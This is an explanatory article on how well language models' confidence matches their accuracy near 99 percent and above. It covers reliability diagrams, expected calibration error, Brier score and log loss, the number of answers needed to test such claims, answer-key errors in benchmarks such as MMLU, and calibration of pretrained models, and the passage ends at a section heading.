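# Calibration of Language Models at Very High Confidence

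## What does it mean to be calibrated at 99 percent?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. A user can ask a model how sure it is of an answer, and an engineer can often read its confidence from its internal probabilities. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right.

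The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates the criterion that the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1982. It should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast of rain, and the same should hold for every other figure the forecaster uses. For a language model, the criterion applies to answers instead of days. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each made with 70 percent confidence. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, and overconfident if only four are. Checking calibration at 99 percent takes many more answers, because a calibrated model should get only about ten out of 1,000 wrong. At 99.9 percent, it should get about one wrong.

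Calibration differs from accuracy, and a calibrated model's confidence may not be useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination and measure it separately from calibration.

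Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose a model assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 400 answers. It gets 285 of the 300 easy questions right (95 percent) and 75 of the 100 hard ones (75 percent). Overall it is right on 360 of 400, or exactly 90 percent, but it is underconfident on the easy questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports this pattern of overconfidence on hard question sets and underconfidence on easy ones in real models. A claim that a model is "calibrated at 99 percent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions. The claim also can't apply to a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

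### Reliability diagrams

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) became the standard reference for using these diagrams with neural networks, which include language models.

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher collects a model's answers to a set of questions, records the confidence of each and whether it was right, and sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. Each bin is plotted as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its answers that were right on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show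 underconfidence. For example, if the answers in a bin have an average confidence of 95 percent but only 80 percent of them are right, the point falls below the diagonal and the model is overconfident there. The same model can be underconfident at one end of the diagram and overconfident at the other.

With ten bins of equal width, all answers from 90 to 100 percent are plotted as a single point, so an answer at 91 percent is grouped with one at 99.9 percent. Michael and colleagues partly avoided this by adding an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100 percent. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the same number of answers in every bin, which makes the bins narrower where answers are concentrated.

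In a reliability diagram, a point that stands for five answers looks just like one that stands for five thousand. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that readers can get the wrong impression at first glance even when a histogram of the counts accompanies the plot. The book also describes a second version of the diagram for yes-or-no questions, in which the vertical axis shows how often the correct answer was "yes" rather than how often the model was right. Overconfidence has a different shape in that version, so it helps to check the axis labels.

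### One question, three kinds of confidence

All this assumes that each answer has a confidence. There are three common ways to get one, and they can give different figures for the same question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. The examples that follow use this question with invented confidence figures.

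**Token probability** is the probability a model assigns to a token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cleanest way to use these is to ask a multiple-choice question with lettered options and read the probability of each letter, as Kadavath and colleagues did. If the letter next to Sugeno's name gets 0.97, that is the token probability of the answer.

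Confidence is harder to measure from token probabilities when the question has no answer options. The name takes several tokens, whose probabilities multiply, so longer answers score lower. "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" also split the probability of a single answer between them. The text before the answer has a large effect too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Averaged over five open models and four question sets, the token score (a geometric mean over the answer's tokens) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

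**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which the research literature mostly calls "verbalized confidence". Wei and colleagues had models give their best guess and a percentage for how likely it was to be correct. A reply might be "Michio Sugeno, 95%". This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers do not let outsiders see token probabilities. But the model generates the "95" as text, just as it generates the name, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the 0.97.

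**Sampled confidence** is measured by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. The answers vary because chatbots normally pick each token at random according to its probability. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer. If 88 of the 100 replies name Sugeno, the sampled confidence is 88 percent. Researchers also have to decide which replies count as the same answer. Wei and colleagues matched the wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.

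Sampling gives only a coarse measure of confidence near 100 percent. With 100 repeats, the smallest step is one percentage point, so 99 and 99.9 percent are indistinguishable. A model that gives a certain answer only 97 percent of the time will still produce it 100 times in a row in about one trial out of twenty, so even a unanimous result is weaker evidence of near-certainty than it seems.

The question about the award has produced three confidence values, 0.97, 95 percent and 88 percent, and no rule makes one of them the model's real confidence. Each comes from a different signal with its own calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so any claim about calibration should specify which signal it refers to.

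### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a language model in stages, and the stages pull its probabilities in different directions.

In pretraining, the training procedure goes through a very large amount of text and adjusts the model at each point to give more probability to the token that came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident miss adds a large penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this penalty favors a basic form of calibration, because if scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down would lower the average penalty, further training could easily make that improvement. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

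Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It usually keeps the next-token prediction objective but uses a much smaller collection of example conversations that show the kind of reply the developers want. Afterward, the model answers questions, whereas a base model might have continued with a list of further questions.

In preference training, people, or a model that imitates their judgments, pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a "reward model" to those choices and then adjust the language model so that its responses get high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In their standard forms, neither method checks whether answers with a probability of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. Many developers add reinforcement learning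 on problems whose answers a program can check, which usually rewards correct answers regardless of the model's confidence.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often want a single number instead of a diagram, and the one they report most is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the same bins. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

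Here acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the average confidence. The score is the average absolute gap between the two across bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. A perfect score is zero.

Pavlovic works through a case with nine predictions, in which a classifier labels inputs as cat, dog or toad. They fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
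|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| 80–100% | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9, or 0.104. This figure does not show that the middle bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident. Because it is an average, it can also be small even when there is a serious gap between confidence and accuracy among a few answers near 100 percent.

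The calculation needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply the marks, but developers seldom publish the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include some.

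### Why the last percentage point matters

Whether 99 percent is confident enough depends on what happens when the answer is wrong. Suppose a program pays invoices whenever a model judges them genuine. A right decision gains G, and a wrong one costs L. If the model is right with probability p, acting gains pG − (1 − p)L on average, and that is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If a correct payment saves one dollar of staff time and a wrong one loses 99 dollars, the program should act only above 99 percent. If a wrong one loses 999 dollars, the threshold is 99.9 percent. (This takes doing nothing to be free. If holding an invoice back costs an amount A, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(L + G).)

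Several tests of language models use this rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, awarded one point for a right answer and deducted up to 100 for a wrong one, which puts the highest threshold for answering at 100/101, just over 99 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose setting the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, which is 9 points at a target of 90 percent and 99 points at 99 percent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scheme but warns that such a rule supplies an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its true chance of being right.

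The p in the formula is the true frequency of right answers, but the program has only the model's confidence to use in its place. Suppose the model's confidence is 99.9 percent and the true frequency is 99 percent. In the case with the 999-dollar loss, the calculated average profit is zero, but the program actually loses an average of nine dollars per invoice. The same error of 0.9 percentage points costs less than two cents near the middle of the scale, where a bet wins or loses one dollar and the break-even point is 50 percent. In general, overstating the frequency by d costs d × (L + G) per action, so a small miscalibration costs more as the stakes that justify a strict threshold rise.

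A confidence of 99.9 percent claims an error rate ten times lower than a confidence of 99 percent, but the two percentages look close. The difference is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| Confidence | Expected errors in 10,000 answers | Odds of being right | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
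| 99.9% | 10 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds roughly 2.3 to the natural logarithm of the odds. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds only 0.2, according to *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values*. The physicist E. T. Jaynes preferred to multiply the base-10 logarithm of the odds by ten and express the result in decibels, a convention that *A method to implement continuous characters in digital identification keys* uses to identify species. On his scale, 99 percent is about 20 decibels and 99.9 percent is about 30.

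Log-odds also suit the way language models compute. A model gives each option a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When there are only two options, the log-odds of the first are its score minus the other's. Engineers can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature, and a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. A temperature of 1.5 reduces log-odds of 6.91 to 4.60, which turns 99.9 percent into 99 percent.

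A confidence of 100 percent can't be placed on the log-odds scale, because its log-odds are infinite. The threshold for acting, L/(L + G), stays below 1 however large the loss L is, so a program that took a confidence of 100 percent at face value would act on it whatever the stakes. A single wrong answer at that confidence is enough to show that the figure was too high.

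## What do average calibration scores hide about the top of the scale?

A model's expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, can be close to zero even when its near-certain answers are wrong dozens of times more often than its confidence implies. Part of the problem comes from averaging, which other scores can partly fix. The rest comes from the tests, many of which have too few questions or too many answer-key errors to check a claim of 99.9 percent confidence.

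### How large gaps vanish in the average

Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers with confidence above 90 percent. Half have a confidence of 91 percent, and 95 percent of those are right. The other half have a confidence of 99.9 percent, and 95.9 percent of those are right. If the confidence scale is divided into ten equal bins, all 2,000 answers fall in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95.45 percent, so the measured gap is zero. But the second group contains 41 errors, and a calibrated model would have made one. The average hides the extra errors because the first group was more accurate than its confidence implied.

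This cancellation doesn't help anyone who acts on the model's confidence. The invoice program with a 99 percent threshold would act only on the second group, and at 95.9 percent accuracy it would lose about $3.10 per invoice.

Bins five points wide would separate the two groups and raise the ECE from zero to four points, with no change in the model. Ullah and Zhang (2024) warn in *Labels in Extremes* that wide bins can make results look deceptively good in this way. The number of bins also matters in real data. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained a classifier to read a model's confidence from its internal state. On the same 842 questions, the classifier's ECE was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

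High accuracy can also keep the ECE low. A model that puts 100 percent on every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so if it scores 95 percent on a test, its ECE is only five points. If a better version scores 99 percent, the ECE falls to one point, although the model still puts 100 percent on every answer. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this among the known limitations of the measure. This limitation matters more as models improve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, and the top five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt. A model at that level could put 100 percent on every answer and still have an ECE of two to four points.

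On a multiple-choice test, scoring the probability of every option instead of only the one the model chose also shrinks the ECE. Most options are wrong and get low probabilities, so the average includes many easy predictions. If a model gives its chosen option 99.7 percent and each of the other three 0.1 percent, and is right 95 percent of the time, the ECE is 4.7 points counting only the chosen options and 2.35 counting all four. With ten options, all counted, the same overconfidence would give 0.94.

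Ullah and Zhang found an extreme case of this in models that choose labels for documents from a very long list. One model, tested on a collection of legal texts, had a calibration error of 0.05 over all labels, which looks almost perfect, but 9.25 over the five labels it ranked highest.

They also show that a model can be calibrated for each option separately and still be overconfident in its choices. In their example, two inputs are equally common. The model gives option 1 a probability of 0.7 on both, which is right on average because the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. It gives option 2 the correct probabilities, 0.9 on the first input and 0.4 on the second. So on the second input it chooses option 1 with a confidence of 0.7, but that choice is right only 60 percent of the time. Choosing the option with the highest probability tends to select cases where the model has overestimated.

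### Brier score and log loss

Two common scores, the Brier score and log loss, don't use bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss applies the logarithmic penalty from pretraining to whole answers. The penalty is −ln p for a right answer at confidence p and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, averaged over all answers and measured in nats. Lower is better for both scores, and both are strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

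ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, made the Brier score their main measure because the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25 percent gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models they tested did worse than that.

Near 100 percent, the two scores penalize the same mistake by very different amounts. For a model whose answers are right 96 percent of the time, the next table shows how much each claimed confidence level adds to the expected score, compared with claiming 96 percent.

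| Claimed confidence | Added Brier score | Added log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.0009 | 0.026 |
| 99.9% | 0.0015 | 0.11 |
| 99.99% | 0.0016 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.0016 | infinite |

When claims made at 99.9 percent confidence are right 96 percent of the time, the error adds (0.999 − 0.96)², or 0.0015, to the expected Brier score. It adds 0.96 ln(0.96/0.999) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.001), or about 0.11 nats, to the expected log loss. A claim of 53.9 percent where the truth is 50 has the same gap of 3.9 points and adds the same 0.0015 to the Brier score, but it adds only 0.003 nats to the log loss, about one thirty-sixth as much.

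The Brier score and log loss weight strict thresholds differently. An inflated claim does harm when the threshold for acting lies between the true frequency and the claim. If the total stakes L + G are the same for every decision, the Brier score adds up this harm with equal weight at every threshold from 0 to 100 percent. Log loss weights the harm at threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 percent and about 1,000 at 99.9 percent.

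Log loss becomes infinite after a wrong answer at 100 percent because the model gave the error a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. The average then stays infinite even after a million right answers. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the outcomes are independent, the summed log score measures how likely the forecaster considered the whole set of them. If the forecaster gave any outcome that occurred a probability of zero, the probability of the whole set is also zero.

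Infinite scores are of little use for comparing models, so researchers often put a floor under the probability. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a floor of 0.001 and proves that the resulting score is no longer proper. The problem is at the top of the scale, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 6.9 nats whether the reported confidence is 99.9 or 100 percent, while a right answer scores slightly better at 100. A model whose true chance of being right is above about 99.7 percent therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 100 percent, a problem the Brier score avoids because it needs no floor.

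Researchers disagree about how far to trust the Brier score here. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that it should not be used to compare forecasts at all, because it uses plain differences between probabilities when people care about ratios. For example, suppose two models are both right 99 percent of the time, but one claims 100 percent confidence and the other 97.9. The first gets the better Brier score because its claim is off by 1 point instead of 1.1, even though it treats errors as impossible when they occur once in a hundred answers.

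*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) describes the Brier score as suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. Telling 99 from 99.9 percent confidence means telling a 1 percent chance of error from a 0.1 percent chance, so the log score is the better choice at the top of the scale. But a single error in the answer key can then dominate the result or make it infinite.

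### Calibration without discrimination

A model that is right 95 percent of the time and reports 95 percent for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help identify the errors. Someone who wanted to double-check the riskiest tenth of its answers would have to pick them at random.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always reports 95 percent scores 0.5, the same as chance, and a model that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones scores 1. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because a model can be calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

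AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a model gave 99.9 percent to every right answer and 99.8 percent to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1. AUROC for the whole scale can also be high just because answers at 50 percent are wrong more often than answers at 95 percent, even if answers at 99 percent are wrong as often as answers at 99.9 percent. To learn whether the order is informative at the top, a researcher has to compute AUROC on the top answers alone.

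Ghosh and colleagues show how far calibration and discrimination can come apart in practice. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions and compared stated confidence, sampled confidence from ten answers per question, and the classifier that reads the internal state. For the analysis they used a decomposition of the Brier score by the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

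Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it was the same for all three signals.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
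| Classifier on internal state | 0.0338 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampled confidence | 0.0680 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Its ECE is low because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, which was only 28 percent on these questions. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 50 percent. Its ECE therefore provides almost no evidence about calibration at the top of the scale, where there were hardly any answers to measure.

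### How many answers a test needs

Even a perfect choice of score can't make up for a shortage of answers. Suppose a model makes no errors in n answers at a given confidence. To conclude, at the usual 95 percent level, that its true accuracy p₀ is at least 99 percent, a researcher needs enough answers that a model at 99 percent would have had no more than a 5 percent chance of such a clean run:

$$p_0^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

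| Accuracy to support | Answers needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The number of answers needed, if none are wrong, is about three divided by the claimed error rate. If the model makes one error, the requirement rises to about 470 answers for 99 percent and about 4,740 for 99.9 percent. Even a model much better than the claim can fail the error-free test. A model that is right 99.99 percent of the time has a tenth of the errors that a 99.9 percent claim allows, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 2,995 answers.

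All of these must be answers the model gave at the confidence in question, so the full test must be larger still. Confidence Bench has 200 questions, too few to support a figure of 99 percent even if a model answered all of them correctly at that confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times, but repeating a question does not add an independent one. With 544 correct answers out of 544, Humanity's First Exam could support a claim of about 99.4 percent at most, and even that is generous because its prompts come in families of four closely related ones.

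Small samples also make it hard to measure how overconfident a model is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on predicting events traded on the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 made only 20 predictions at 90 percent or more, with an average confidence of about 95 percent, and 14 came true. A 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on these predictions runs from about 48 to 86 percent. The model was overconfident on these questions, but the gap could be anywhere from 9 to 47 points.

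### Wrong answer keys

A larger test doesn't help if its answer key is wrong too often. When a model confidently gives the right answer and the key is wrong, the test counts that answer as a confident error.

The best-documented case is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49 percent of all questions contain errors. Some have the wrong option marked as correct, while others are unclear, have several right options, or have none. In virology, 57 percent of the checked questions had errors.

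More recent models have exposed further mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 of them, all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. The key's answer was that both would fall, while the models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would not change.

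Gema and colleagues had already caught 34 of these errors, so 29 were new. Adding those 29 to the 85 corrections from the earlier review that fell among these questions gives 114 known wrong keys, or 2.1 percent. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 3,000 answers at 99.9 percent confidence and gets three wrong. Wrong keys at a rate of 2.1 percent would add about 63 apparent errors, so the model would seem to err 22 times as often as it claimed. Testing a claim of 99.9 percent requires a key with well under one error per thousand questions.

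Other tests have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that wrong answer keys cap the achievable score on ArabicMMLU at about 96 percent. Its own audit removed 935 of the 15,675 questions (6 percent) from a related test of Arabic dialects. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited a medical benchmark, and removing the 125 questions whose flags were confirmed raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points.

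Mistakes in a test's answer key distort the measured error rate most among near-certain answers. In a group of answers given at 60 percent confidence, most of the errors are the model's own, and a few wrong keys hardly change the total. At 99.9 percent, there are so few real errors that wrong keys can easily outnumber them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for, because annotation errors concentrate there.

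However, some confident errors are real model failures rather than mistakes in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes more than half of model failures to label noise on most of the benchmarks it examined, but it also found real failures among them. Models can also agree on a wrong answer when the key is right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images and found that when two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent when the questions were shuffled. Deleting every question on which the models agree on an answer that differs from the key would therefore remove some of their shared, confident mistakes and make them look more reliable than they are.

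Agreement also misses many errors, including 51 of the 85 known ones in Yue and Vance's comparison. An audit that looks only at disputed questions leaves out those where a model matched a wrong answer key and got credit for it, a limitation that *Jais 3* acknowledges in its own method. It is sounder for people to check every recorded error at the top of the scale, which is feasible because there are few, and a random sample of the answers marked right.

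### Better ways to report the top of the scale

One alternative to the ECE is the maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the average. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, suggests it for applications where large errors have serious consequences. But the largest gap may lie far from the top of the scale and come from a handful of answers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008 at the highest of five confidence levels, yet its maximum calibration error was 0.5 because of a gap at another level. Errors within a bin can also still cancel out, so the measure would still be zero in the example with 2,000 answers.

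Bins with equal numbers of answers work better there. Two such bins would split the 2,000 answers at the right place and show a gap of four points in each. They stop helping when a model gives the same confidence most of the time. If 80 percent of its answers have a confidence of exactly 100, no bin boundary can separate them.

Michael and colleagues used a separate bin for exactly 100 percent. Such a bin is worth having in any report because it takes little effort to add and keeps claims of certainty apart from claims of 95 percent. The remaining answers still need narrower bins, for example with boundaries at 95, 99 and 99.9 percent.

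Within each group, the number of errors is more informative than the gap in percentage points. The next table shows the 2,000 answers again with Wilson confidence intervals, which work well for proportions close to 0 or 100 percent. It also gives the gap in log-odds.

| Confidence | Answers | Expected errors | Actual errors | 95% interval for the error rate | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
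| 91% | 1,000 | 90 | 50 | 3.8–6.5% | −0.63 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 41 | 3.0–5.5% | +3.75 |

The two four-point gaps, which looked equal in the ECE, are now different. The model made a little over half the expected number of errors in the first group and 41 times the expected number in the second. Log-odds can't be used when the model claims 100 percent confidence or a group has no errors, which leaves the raw counts and the interval.

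Some researchers report average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do alongside the Brier score. Unlike ECE, this difference shows whether a model is over- or underconfident. But errors can cancel across the entire scale, not just within a bin, so it is even less suited to measuring calibration at the top.

### What carries over from extreme weather

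Statisticians who forecast rare events such as violent storms have developed a theory of "tail calibration", but it deals with a somewhat different problem from calibration at very high confidence. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) covers forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as rainfall, where the tail consists of extreme amounts of rain. For a language model, the outcome is only right or wrong, and "extreme" describes the confidence.

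Their definition requires a forecast to give the right probability that the outcome exceeds a high threshold, and the right distribution of how far beyond it the outcome goes. Only the first requirement has a counterpart for answers that are simply right or wrong, because it compares how often an event happens with the average probability the forecasts gave it. For a model's errors in a group of answers, that comparison is the ratio of actual to expected errors, which was 41 in the example.

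Allen and colleagues also prove that ordinary calibration does not guarantee calibration in the tail. The theorem concerns distributions over real-valued outcomes, so it does not apply directly to language models, but they too can be well calibrated over all cases and poorly calibrated in the cases that matter most. The paper also discusses a result that does not carry over, which is that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. With only two outcomes, the forecast is a single number, and any strictly proper score will detect an error in it given enough answers. The Brier score may need a very large number of answers, because it adds less than one millionth to the average penalty when a model claims 99.99 percent confidence and is right 99.9 percent of the time.

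The weather literature also shows that selecting cases by outcome can make a good forecaster look bad. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that models averaged 69 to 80 percent confidence on the predictions they got wrong, and treats this as a sign of poor awareness of uncertainty. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 75 percent every time would also average 75 percent confidence on their wrong predictions. To test calibration, researchers have to select answers by confidence and then count the errors.

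Improving calibration in the tail may also worsen it elsewhere. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found that three kinds of model, from simple formulas to neural networks, all gave miscalibrated forecasts of extreme wind speeds in the UK. Adding a penalty for this during training improved the forecasts of extremes but made those for ordinary winds worse. Whether language models face the same trade-off would have to be tested separately, and an average over all answers would be a poor test.

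## Are pretrained models calibrated when their token probabilities are near 1?

Base models, which have had only pretraining, are usually well calibrated when researchers average over the whole confidence scale, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Above 99 percent confidence, both the measurements and the theory give much weaker support for good calibration. One of the few published results on the extremes, from 2022, showed overconfidence.

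### Multiple-choice tests in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used every multiple-choice task in the BIG-bench collection of language model tests, as well as MMLU and three other question sets. They measured a model's confidence in each option by the token probability of that option's letter.

The largest models were close to perfectly calibrated. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. It was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. But there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks, so a high score on a task did not indicate that the model's confidence on that task was reliable.

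Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out the answer instead of a letter. It was also worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, a model only has to compare the options with one another. It can give B a probability of 99 percent because A, C and D look absurd, without independently estimating whether B is true.

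To test how models judge single answers, the team turned each BIG-bench question into two true-or-false items, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer. The model had to say whether the proposed answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated over most of the scale but overconfident "near the tails". When it gave a probability near 1 that an answer was true, the answer was true less often than that. The paper shows this as a curve and doesn't report an error rate for it.

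Models did worse at judging answers they had written themselves. Without solved examples in the prompt, the probabilities they gave to "true" were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 percent, so few were near 100 percent. With 20 solved examples, calibration was much better.

The charts in the paper also blur the top of the scale. Their ten equally full bins pool the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, so on a test with four options per question the top bin covers the favored answers to about 40 percent of the questions. It can therefore combine answers at 92 percent with answers at 99.99. (For the ECE, the team counted only the favored option.)

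OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known plot of a base model's calibration. It shows the pretrained model's results on a subset of MMLU, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. A second plot shows much worse calibration after post-training.

The figure of 0.007 averages over the probabilities of A, B, C and D, not only the option GPT-4 favored. This makes it less reassuring about the top bin than it looks. If the four probabilities for each question add up to 1, and one option is right, too much confidence in some bins must be matched by too little in others. So if the top bin holds a share $w$ of all the option probabilities and overstates accuracy by $g$,

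$$\text{ECE} \ge 2wg$$

Suppose GPT-4 gave its favored letter a probability above 90 percent on 60 percent of the questions. The top bin would then hold 15 percent of the option probabilities, and an ECE of 0.007 would allow a gap between confidence and accuracy of up to 0.007/(2 × 0.15), or 2.3 percentage points. Answers with an average confidence of 98 percent might be right only 95.7 percent of the time, which is more than twice the error rate that their confidence implies. The ECE can't rule out this much overconfidence, though the plot gives no reason to suspect it.

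The general verdict has lasted. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still describe base models as "reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks".

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, so the result needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple give the most detailed one, which builds on earlier theory about other kinds of classifiers.

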